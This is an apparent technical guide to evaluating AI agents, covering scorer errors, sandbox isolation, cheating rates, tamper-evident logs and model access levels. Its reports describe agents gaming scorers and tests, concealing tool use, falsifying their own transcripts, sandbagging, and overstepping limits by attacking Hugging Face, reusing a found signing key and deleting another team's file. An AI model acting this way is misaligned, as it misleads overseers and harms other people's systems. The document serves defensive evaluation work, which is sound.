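Agents' own accounts are least reliable when they have broken a rule. Minh Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a chess engine in all 20 games of a test of its own ability and never mentioned the engine in its final output. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models that had tried to cheat did not always admit it when questioned, and called the behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases.

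A final-state check shows the outcome but not how the agent reached it. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, agents must produce a particular effect on a server by exploiting a specified vulnerability. CAISI found that several models had produced the effect, such as an unresponsive server, without using the vulnerability. If the method matters, the scorer also needs evidence from the transcript or server logs.

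### How scorer errors change the pass rate

In the running example, the agent solves 300 of 1,000 runs. Suppose the scorer rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. It passes 294 of the 300 correct answers and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so the reported rate is 32.9%:

0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.329

More than a tenth of the passes are wrong. Adding runs would not reduce this 2.9-point error, just as it would not reduce the error from counting crashes as failures. The error is worse when success is rare. At a true rate of 5%, the same scorer would report 9.65%, nearly double, while at a true rate of 90%, it would report 88.7%. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities that few models have.

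An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the result. If *a* is the share of wrong answers accepted and *r* the share of right answers rejected, then:

true rate = (reported rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

Here that gives (0.329 − 0.05) / 0.93 = 0.30. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the evaluator estimated that the scorer accepted 3% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 31.5%. Error rates can also differ between models, since one model's wrong answers may look more convincing than another's.

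### How to estimate the errors

Running the scorer on a reference solution checks whether it rejects correct work. This check is easy to pass, because the person who wrote the scorer often had the same solution in mind. A second solution, written by someone who has read only the instruction, is more likely to expose a requirement that the scorer enforces but the instruction doesn't state.

Running an agent that does nothing checks whether any scenario can be passed without work. The evaluator should run this agent through the whole harness, because just giving the scorer an empty string won't reveal faults in the starting state or timeout handling. If the agent passes none of 200 scenarios, the evaluator has checked for the simplest kind of false pass but still knows little about whether the scorer accepts plausible wrong answers.

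Deliberate wrong answers test whether the scorer accepts answers it should reject. For the login-log scenario, good choices would be the second most frequent address and the right address in the wrong file. If the scorer accepts 20 of 400 such answers, the estimated acceptance rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But agents make mistakes that test authors don't think of, so this rate may not apply to real runs.

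Reviewers can measure an evaluation's errors by grading a sample of its runs by hand. In the example, the scorer passes 329 runs and fails 671. Reviewers could grade 100 from each group without seeing the scorer's verdict. They would find about 11 wrong passes and one wrong failure, so they would estimate the true number of solved runs as 329 × 0.89 + 671 × 0.01, or about 300. The sampling error is roughly 1 percentage point, provided the reviewers are right.

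This sample is worth the effort because automated labels are sometimes wrong. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 8,229 runs that automated detection treated as harmless and nobody reviewed by hand. It estimates, from runs that people did review, that 6% of those labels are wrong, or nearly 500 runs. Scoring code written by a model needs at least as much checking. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models generated both the tasks and the code that classified the responses. Human reviewers found that 88% of the tasks with a deliberate loophole worked reliably as intended, but only 64% of those without one did.

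### Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

These checks assume that the agent leaves the scorer alone. If scoring takes place in the sandbox where the agent worked, the agent may have changed the tests or the programs that run them. For a coding task, a safer sequence is:

1. When the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, the harness freezes the sandbox. It pauses every program and closes the network connections.
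2. The harness copies out only the files that the scenario defines as the answer, up to a fixed size.
3. It puts those files in a new container, which starts from the original image and has no network access.
4. The new container runs the submitted code on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
5. A scorer outside the container compares the outputs with the expected answers.

The expected answers stay out of the new container because the agent's code runs there. This requires extra work for benchmarks that store inputs and answers in the same test file. Restoring the original test files before scoring, as SWE-bench Verified does, takes less work. CAISI found that models sometimes edited the tests on that benchmark, but the edits never worked because the scorer reset the files. However, the restored tests still share a container with the submitted code.

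Freezing the sandbox matters because a program can keep running after the agent submits its answer. In the ExploitGym runs at OpenAI, METR found that agents left programs running after submission to gather information about the scorer and send it to the other agents.

Freezing doesn't suit every scenario. If the task is to set up a web server, the scorer needs it running. The harness can restart the server from the saved disk in a fresh container, but the instruction must then say that the server has to survive a restart. Otherwise the scorer will reject correct work. In the email scenario, the mail server should run in its own container from the start, so the harness can freeze the agent's sandbox and still query the server.

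The harness should keep its credentials, the flags and the grading instructions outside the sandbox. A flag should be random and new for each run, so that an agent can't calculate it. A model grader needs no tools, and the harness should accept only a fixed set of verdicts from it. These restrictions limit the damage if an answer contains instructions to the grader, though the grader may still give a wrong verdict.

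Agents also shouldn't see other runs' submissions or scores. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The teams in these experiments shared their work by design, but a shared cache or package server can expose agents to each other's work by accident.

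### What agents tried on the ExploitGym scorer

In the day and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they used their message board mostly to find ways to fool the ExploitGym scorer. The instructions said a run would fail unless the agent used the specified vulnerability. METR cites an estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the targets.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents could produce correct flags without attacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected a model to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. Agents that had seen the correct flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at it.

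METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the flags would have passed. Agents spent days trying to get past the missing check, and some worked on falsifying their own transcripts. Agents also tried to replace their targets with easier versions. The targets ran in separate containers, and METR saw no successful replacement in the period it investigated, up to 13 July.

Because OpenAI's configuration lacked this check, a pass showed only that the agent had submitted the right flag, not that it had exploited the bug. If OpenAI used the same configuration for its count of about 700 solved scenarios, that count may include scenarios where the agent obtained the flag in another way.

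The expected check discouraged agents from submitting flags they already had, but it also gave hundreds of them a reason to study the scorer. That research led to the Hugging Face attack. CAISI advises evaluators to state only the rules they intend to enforce, and to enforce them through transcript review or a second scorer.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, an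 agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

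In July, AISI instead tested models on cyber exercises in which they had to find flags, and counted any attempt to go outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule, whether or not it succeeded. A monitoring model read each run's reasoning and actions. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

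Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, as The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks training methods matter more. AISI's rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

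Both sets of rates depend on recognising cheating, which is difficult in long transcripts. Meta's benchmark HackBench contains 169 records of research agents that cheated, and the researchers inserted the cheating in most of them. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a typical record is over a million characters long and contains a single cheating command. Claude Opus 5 was the best model at finding those commands, scoring 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cheating and false alarms.

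CAISI got more reliable results from reviewing models by giving them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count, and by combining the verdicts of several models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead adds loopholes that software can monitor to its tasks. The software reliably detects the use of these loopholes, but an agent may find others.

### How to count a cheated run

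The evaluator first has to decide whether the run broke a clear rule. In the chess test, the prompt said it was measuring "your ability", which could reasonably include the tools provided. When Minh Hoang added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. If the rule was ambiguous, the scenario should be fixed and rerun on every model.

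How clear violations are scored can change the result a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating.

| Treatment of passes that involved cheating | Average score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 41.5% |
| Exclude them | About 31% |
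| Count them as failures | 26.1% |

Excluding cheated runs probably makes the models look too good. Agents have more reason to cheat on tasks they can't solve, so exclusion tends to remove the hardest tasks from the average. It also lets each model's cheating determine which tasks count towards its score. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Using one rule throughout would be simpler, since nobody knows in advance how common cheating will be.

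Counting cheating runs as failures is the best default for comparing models, because the agent didn't complete the task within the rules. In safety testing, though, this could hide a dangerous ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. In Kouremetis's data, the average honest solve rate would be 26.1% if the agents could have honestly solved none of the tasks they cheated on, and 41.5% if they could have solved all of them. A safety evaluation should report that range and separately describe any cheating that required real skill, such as breaking into the scorer's machine.

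Closing the loophole and repeating the scenario narrows the range better than a stricter prompt does. Kouremetis's strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more under stricter prompts, though some of those increases may be due to chance, since each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

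Failed cheating attempts need a separate count. An agent may try to cheat, fail and then solve the task properly. If the transcript shows that the solution didn't depend on the attempt, the run can count as a pass in a capability score, while the attempt still counts towards the cheating rate.

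## Recording and storing evidence

Sometimes only the transcript shows whether an agent passed a test honestly, for example by recording where the agent first saw the flag. An evaluator can check this months later only if the harness kept the relevant records and nobody, including the agent, could change them.

### What a record has to contain

A record is complete when someone who took no part in the evaluation can check the result from it. Inspect writes one log for each task it evaluates, and the log covers most of what such a person needs. UK AISI's *Log Files* and *inspect_ai.log* describe the log format.

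| What to keep | What it lets someone check | In an Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and code versions | Which test and which scorer ran | Task version, code commit and package versions |
| Image hash | Which files the agent started with | No field of its own, only the sandbox type and configuration file |
| Model identifier and dates | Which model answered, and when | Model name, and start and end times for each run |
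| Settings | Whether two results are comparable | Launch settings and any later changes |
| Every model call | What the model read and wrote | Messages and events, with raw requests for only a few calls by default |
| Tool arguments and returned values | What the agent asked for and what came back | Messages and events |
| Network and host logs | What actually ran and where it connected | No field |
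| Final files | Whether a corrected scorer would give the same result | No field |
| Scorer output and later edits | How the result came about | Scores with their edit history |

The evaluator has to save the missing items separately. Putting their hashes in the log's metadata ties them to the right run.

The recorded commit identifies the code that ran only if the files had no uncommitted changes, so Inspect adds a "dirty" flag when they did. A published result should come from a run without that flag. The recorded launch settings may also be out of date, because an operator can raise or lift a limit while an evaluation is running. Inspect stores each such change with its author, time and reason, and can compute the settings that applied at the end.

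After a crash, Inspect can recover the finished runs and let the operator mark the unfinished ones as terminated. The recovered log can then have the status "success" even though some runs never finished. Comparing the planned number of runs with the number completed shows whether any are missing.

The values that tools return are easy to leave out of a log because the arguments already show what the agent did. Ajenifujah and colleagues tested agents on questions about batches of industrial welds, such as which weld came from the most worn tool. Their harness logged tool calls and arguments, and a later version also logged the returned values. In an audit of 72 attempts, those values let them trace all 15 failures to how the agents handled the tools. Without them, they could not have distinguished an agent that misapplied a rule to correct values from one whose tool returned a wrong value.

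When an evaluator corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and adds the new one, with the editor's name and reason. This doesn't prevent dishonest changes, because anyone who can write to the file can change a score without using the function, and the editor can type in any name.

### Altered transcripts at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the ExploitGym runs at OpenAI. At least 96, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed one word was followed by a different word. The investigators found only alterations that were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler changes. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed at least one altered transcript.

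OpenAI also found that agents had tried to manipulate their records, but said that none of the attempts it observed had affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two findings seem to conflict, because OpenAI supplied METR's transcripts and METR assumed that a grader would have read the same ones. Both could still be true in any of these cases:

- The graders and monitors read a different copy, which the harness recorded somewhere the agents couldn't reach.
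- OpenAI meant that no agent had changed a log after the harness wrote it. METR found no successful case of that either. A log can be intact and still contain a false result, if the result was already false when it reached the harness.
- OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts. Its statement comes from a review of both training and evaluations.

The second explanation best fits the wording of both reports but would make OpenAI's finding less reassuring, since a false result in an intact log can still mislead a monitor. OpenAI could settle the matter by comparing the log its monitors read for the 96 transcripts with an independent record of the commands that ran. OpenAI's statement holds in full if the monitors' log has the real commands, but only for later edits if it has the false ones. Neither report includes this comparison, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published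 its own.

Missing material was more common than altered material. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' containers had erased recent history. The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, so METR had to reconstruct the times and used 20 exact times from OpenAI to check its method. A harness that records the time of each action as it happens avoids this work.

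### Collecting evidence from outside the sandbox

The best protection against a false transcript is a second record of the same events, made somewhere the agent can't reach. The proxy or harness can record every model call, the firewall every connection, and a sensor on the host every program that starts. If the transcript shows a harmless file listing at the moment the firewall logged a connection to an outside server, someone should investigate the mismatch.

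A sensor inside the agent's own virtual machine is weaker than one outside it, because an agent that takes over the machine can switch it off. The sensor should send each log entry off the machine immediately, so that entries from before the takeover survive. OpenAI is adding sensors on its hosts, along with a common standard for monitoring networks, identities and the systems that manage its clusters.

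Logging also has to keep working when an evaluator turns safeguards off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off the blocking of dangerous requests on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The setting also switched off logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Dangerous-capability tests remove the same kind of safeguard on purpose, so blocking and logging should have separate switches.

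The harness has to start recording before the agent starts working, because investigators usually can't recover short-lived evidence unless recording was already on. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory disappear first, followed by the exact text sent to the model and the network traffic in transit. Logs last longer, and model weights and training data last longest.

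The harness should send each record it collects to write-once storage, where files can't be changed or deleted until a set date. The harness needs permission to add files but not to remove them, and someone outside the evaluation team should control the date. Ordinary cloud storage doesn't give this protection. For example, UK AISI warns that files in Hugging Face's storage buckets can be overwritten, and recommends a unique location for each shared set of runs.

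### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes later changes to records visible. The harness computes each record's hash from the record itself and the previous record's hash, so changing any record changes every hash that follows.

A toy hash chain computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the number in the new record, dividing by 1,009 and keeping the remainder. For the first record, the previous hash is 0. Suppose an agent's code passes 3 of 12 tests and fails the scenario, and somebody later edits the log to show a pass.

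| Record | Original | Hash | After the edit | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests run | 12 | 0 × 31 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Tests passed | 3 | 12 × 31 + 3 = 375 | 12 | 12 × 31 + 12 = 384 |
| 3. Score | 0 | 375 × 31 + 0 = 11,625, remainder 526 | 1 | 384 × 31 + 1 = 11,905, remainder 806 |

Anyone who kept the original final hash, 526, can see that the edited log doesn't match it. With the toy formula, it's easy to forge a record that keeps the same hash, because many different records give the same remainder. A real chain uses a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

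Even a real chain leaves several things unproved:

- **Whether the records were true.** If an agent falsifies a result before the harness records it, the false result gets a valid hash.
- **Whether anything is missing.** An action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. If someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.
- **Whether someone rebuilt the chain.** A person who controls all the records can change one and recompute every later hash.
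- **Whether there were other runs.** An evaluator could run the test five times, chain each attempt correctly and show only the best one.

A harness can expose deleted records or a rebuilt chain by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of records to an outside party. This covers records up to the last message sent. Registering each run with that party before it starts makes it harder to hide unwanted results. Detecting false results still requires a second record from outside the sandbox. Corrections should be added to the end of the chain as new records so that the originals stay in place.

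### How much storage the example needs

The harness resends the context at every call, so the running example sends 1.02 billion input tokens. Storing every prompt in full takes about 4 GB at 4 bytes a token. If the harness stores repeated text only once, it keeps just the final 40,000-token context from each run, or about 160 MB for all 1,000 runs.

The difference grows with the length of the run. If each run made 100 calls instead of 50, storing whole prompts would take about 16 GB, four times as much, while storing text once would take 320 MB, only twice as much. UK AISI reports that storing repeated messages once, together with better compression, typically makes agent benchmark logs ten times smaller, with larger reductions for longer tasks.

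If a log stores each piece of text only once, it also needs to record which pieces went into each model call. In long runs, the scaffold may replace older parts of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. The final conversation then no longer shows what the model read earlier.

Text takes up so little storage that there is little reason to discard any of it. Copies of a sandbox's memory or disk are much larger. At 2 GB per run, memory copies for all 1,000 runs in the example would take 2 TB. A sensible compromise is to keep all text, network logs and submitted files, and to save full copies only for runs that a monitor flags or ends. Ten such runs would add 20 GB.

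### Reviewing more transcripts than people can read

A transcript of 40,000 tokens is about 30,000 words, or two hours of reading. Reading the transcripts of all 1,000 runs would take one person about a year of full-time work, so most of the review has to be automated.

UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists several tools that work directly with Inspect's logs, including Inspect Scout, Docent and Lunette. Scanning the logs can find misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that a model recognised the test, according to UK AISI's *Analysis*. Evaluators should keep the original log after importing it into such a tool. Transluce, which develops Docent, describes a conversion that covers messages, scores and metadata, but the original log also contains the detailed event history.

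Text search is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it finds only what someone thought to search for. A reviewing model can recognise behaviour that no keyword would catch, but it costs more to run and makes mistakes. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 runs contain a violation, and the reviewing model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It would flag 4 real cases and about 10 false ones, which a person can check in a few days. At the same rate of false flags, a collection of 481 million transcripts would produce about 4.8 million of them.

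That was the size of Anthropic's largest search for incidents. Its first search had missed some runs because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to decide which runs to check. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to include non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts).

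The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Anthropic already knew about all four, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the search as the way it found them. Finding them again is only a weak test of the method, because Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, and a search that caught just half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The search can also miss incidents at either of its two stages, a simple filter and then Claude's review of the transcripts the filter selects. If each stage catches 90% of the incidents it receives, the whole search catches 81%.

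METR had far fewer transcripts, but many were millions of tokens long. It spent about $400,000 in API credits over six days, and its AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described a malicious code change under a harmless label without making clear that it was deceptive.

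The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. A model from another developer would be a better reviewer, or at least a useful second one. As with live monitors, one review should leave out the reasoning of the model under test.

An evaluator can estimate a reviewer's error rate by adding transcripts with known violations and reading a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer didn't flag. If a sample of 300 contains no violations, the true rate among unflagged transcripts is probably below 1%. A rate below 1% means fewer than ten missed runs in the example, but it could still mean more than four million in Anthropic's collection, so sampling can't rule out rare incidents at that scale.

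Anthropic couldn't check every label from its model graders by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons, such as how often a model attacks with and without a warning, than in a rate from a single grader. A slightly too strict grader affects both sides of a comparison about equally, but it changes a single rate directly.

### What a replay can reproduce

"Replay" can refer to three different checks. Running a corrected scorer on saved files should give the same result every time if the scorer has no randomness. Repeating the agent's commands in a fresh sandbox usually works if the image and the data haven't changed. Running the model again from a saved point gives a new sample of its behaviour, which may differ from the original.

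Inspect can export the configuration from a log and start a new evaluation with it. This repeats the experiment but doesn't recreate the original run.

Sampling new continuations from a transcript can be more useful than reproducing the run exactly, because it lets investigators test what caused an action. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript and let the model continue. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

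Such tests need the exact context at the chosen point. The Mythos 5 run included two compactions, and Anthropic asked the model at different points whether it might be affecting real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that it might be just before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just after it. A replay from the wrong version of the context could therefore produce a very different answer. These experiments also start partway through a run, so the model may continue harmful behaviour already in its context.

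The model may no longer be available. METR couldn't query the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Hosted models can also change without notice, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links an output to the exact model, configuration and time. They consider this a missing capability. Until providers offer it, an outside evaluator usually has to trust the model name the provider returns.

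### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Anthropic found its January incident in August, so deleting transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. Old records also become more useful as evaluators learn what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and got better at finding similar behaviour because it had seen the attack.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the log-keeping rules in the European Union's AI Act as duties for high-risk AI systems, so most evaluators will have to decide for themselves how long to keep evidence. For dangerous-capability tests, several years seems reasonable for text and hashes, which take up little space. Evaluators can delete large memory and disk copies after a few months unless someone is investigating the run. They should suspend all deletion after an incident.

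Keeping records for a long time is risky because they may contain private scenarios, working attacks, personal data and stolen credentials. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. An artefact store containing the same material would be just as useful to an agent, so no sandbox should be able to read it.

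Logs can also be dangerous to open. An agent can write instructions for the reviewing model into its transcript, and rescoring or retrying a log can run code named in it. According to UK AISI's release notes, Inspect's scoring command no longer imports a file just because a log names it as the scorer, but the `trust_log` option still runs code from the task file.

Write-once storage makes personal data hard to remove. One solution is to encrypt each run with its own key and build the hash chain from the encrypted files. Destroying a key makes that run unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The evaluator needs a separate record of who destroyed the key and why, since someone could also destroy a key to hide an embarrassing result.

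Visible reasoning needs its own access rules because developers have commercial reasons to protect it. OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning in the transcripts but limited the published report to thirty verbatim snippets, so METR had to paraphrase others. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so other researchers could check and extend its analysis.

An agent's reasoning can be especially valuable after an incident. METR found that agents wanted to falsify their recorded actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which often described the deception openly. Reasoning may become less revealing if developers train models to make it look harmless. Incident investigators and the people who check monitors should therefore be able to read the reasoning, while teams that train models should need specific permission. Storing reasoning separately from actions makes these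 permissions easier to enforce, and logging who opens each file shows whether people follow them.

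## What black-box, grey-box and white-box access can measure

A model's visible reasoning can reveal a plan, but it is still text that the model wrote, like a reply or a tool call. Some evaluators can also read the probability the model gave to each word, train the model on new examples or record the numbers it computes before it answers. A harness with this access lets them answer questions that they couldn't answer from the model's outputs alone, but it costs more and the results are often harder to interpret.

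### The levels and their rival definitions

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Casper and colleagues added two more terms. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

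Researchers disagree about which kinds of access count as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Charnock and colleagues use the same three categories but set the boundaries differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing whole AI companies, lists each kind of access separately instead of using the three categories.

| What the evaluator gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
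|---|---|---|---|
| Raw visible reasoning | Not listed | Black-box | Model internals |
| A model without safeguards | Not listed | Black-box | Low-mitigation variant |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Sampling interface |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | De facto white-box | Grey-box with the evaluator's own data, white-box with a custom training objective | Fine-tuning |
| Some activations | Grey-box | Grey-box | Model internals |
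| All activations and gradients | De facto white-box | White-box | Model internals |
| A copy of the weights | White-box | Not listed separately | Model weights |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classifies the tracing of a model's internal circuits inconsistently, placing it in the grey range in the text but under white-box access in a caption.

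Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigating AI incidents, use "grey-box" to describe an investigator who has the deployment logs, prompts and tool records but nothing from inside the model. In their example, a financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product. They class the firm's access as grey-box because it holds the logs, but an auditor using Casper's definitions would call it black-box.

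Under the forensic definition, anyone who runs a harness has grey-box access to their own runs. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack fits neither scale well, because METR had transcripts and raw reasoning but couldn't send prompts to the research model, which even black-box access normally allows.

An evaluator's role doesn't determine their level of access, since anyone can have white-box access to a model with public weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) associates internal teams with white-box access, trusted third parties with grey-box and outside researchers with black-box, which describes common practice for closed models. An evaluation report should therefore list what the evaluator could query, read and change. The label "grey-box" is not enough, because it could mean seeing a few token probabilities or being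 able to retrain the model.

### What black-box sampling can rule out

Black-box tests need little beyond the harness in the running example. If the developer provides raw reasoning or a version without safeguards, the harness has to store the reasoning separately and record which version answered. The evaluator can then find out what the product does, what the model can do without safeguards, and what it writes about its plans. The evaluator can still miss rare failures, abilities the model withholds, and behaviour that depends on an input nobody tried.

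Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean runs. With 50 runs in parallel, as in the example, these would take 125 days and cost about $59,000 in input tokens, even with prompt caching. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000.

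The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but the example's 1,000 runs are five attempts at each of 200 scenarios. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the repeated attempts add no information and the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%.

Running more tests doesn't cover kinds of input that the test library lacks. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular password, a million runs without that password won't expose the problem. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Recording activations during the same runs doesn't remove this limit, because the model still processes only the inputs that the harness sends.

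### What token probabilities and fine-tuning add

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the provider's software then picks one. If the harness can read those probabilities, it can measure how likely some rare outputs are without waiting for them to occur. Suppose a forbidden three-token answer starts with a token of probability 0.1, followed by tokens of probability 0.02 and 0.01. The whole answer has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. An evaluator who could only sample would need about 50,000 samples, on average, to see it once.

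The model connection has to request and save these numbers. It must also be able to score text that the evaluator supplies, because the model would rarely write the forbidden answer itself. The method works best for short, fixed answers. An agent can write the same harmful command in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour. That probability also applies only to one exact context, and an agent's context changes with every tool result.

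Fine-tuning can show whether a model is hiding an ability, or "sandbagging", as evaluators call it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with two teams. A red team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to find the two sandbagging models.

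In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their mistakes looked natural.

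In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

In a dangerous-capability test, it matters less whether the model was hiding an ability or had just learned the format. If one example is enough to make a model much more capable, the evaluator should plan for the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend training to remove sandbagging, even though training is an unreliable way to detect it.

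The harness must keep the training examples apart from the test scenarios, give every trained copy its own version name, and train an ordinary model the same way for comparison. The evaluator also needs a correct solution to a task of the same kind, because training on other tasks didn't work in the game. This problem is unsolved for open scenarios. Real sandbagging might also be harder to remove than a password lock that researchers added on purpose.

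### What activations, gradients and weights add

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Evaluators can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict, for example, whether the model's reply is a lie. They can also change the activations during a run to see how the output changes, which is called steering.

Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output, so an attacker can use them to choose changes that make a harmful reply more likely, instead of guessing. An evaluator with a copy of the weights can use all these methods and run the model without the developer.

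Ordinary model-serving software returns none of this, so the harness needs special software or a service at the developer that runs the analysis. It also has to decide what to store. For an illustrative model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes, the activations for one token take up:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB

The activations from a 40,000-token run take up about 52 GB, and those from all 1,000 runs in the example take up 52 TB. The text of those runs fits in 160 MB. These figures count each token once because its activations depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay the same when the scaffold resends the context.

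Keeping one layer reduces the total to about 660 GB. If the harness applies a probe during the run and saves only a 2-byte score for each token, all 1,000 runs need 80 MB, but later researchers can't try a new probe on those scores. Saving the exact tokens and running them through the model again when somebody needs the activations is often better, and this works as long as the evaluator can still use the same weights.

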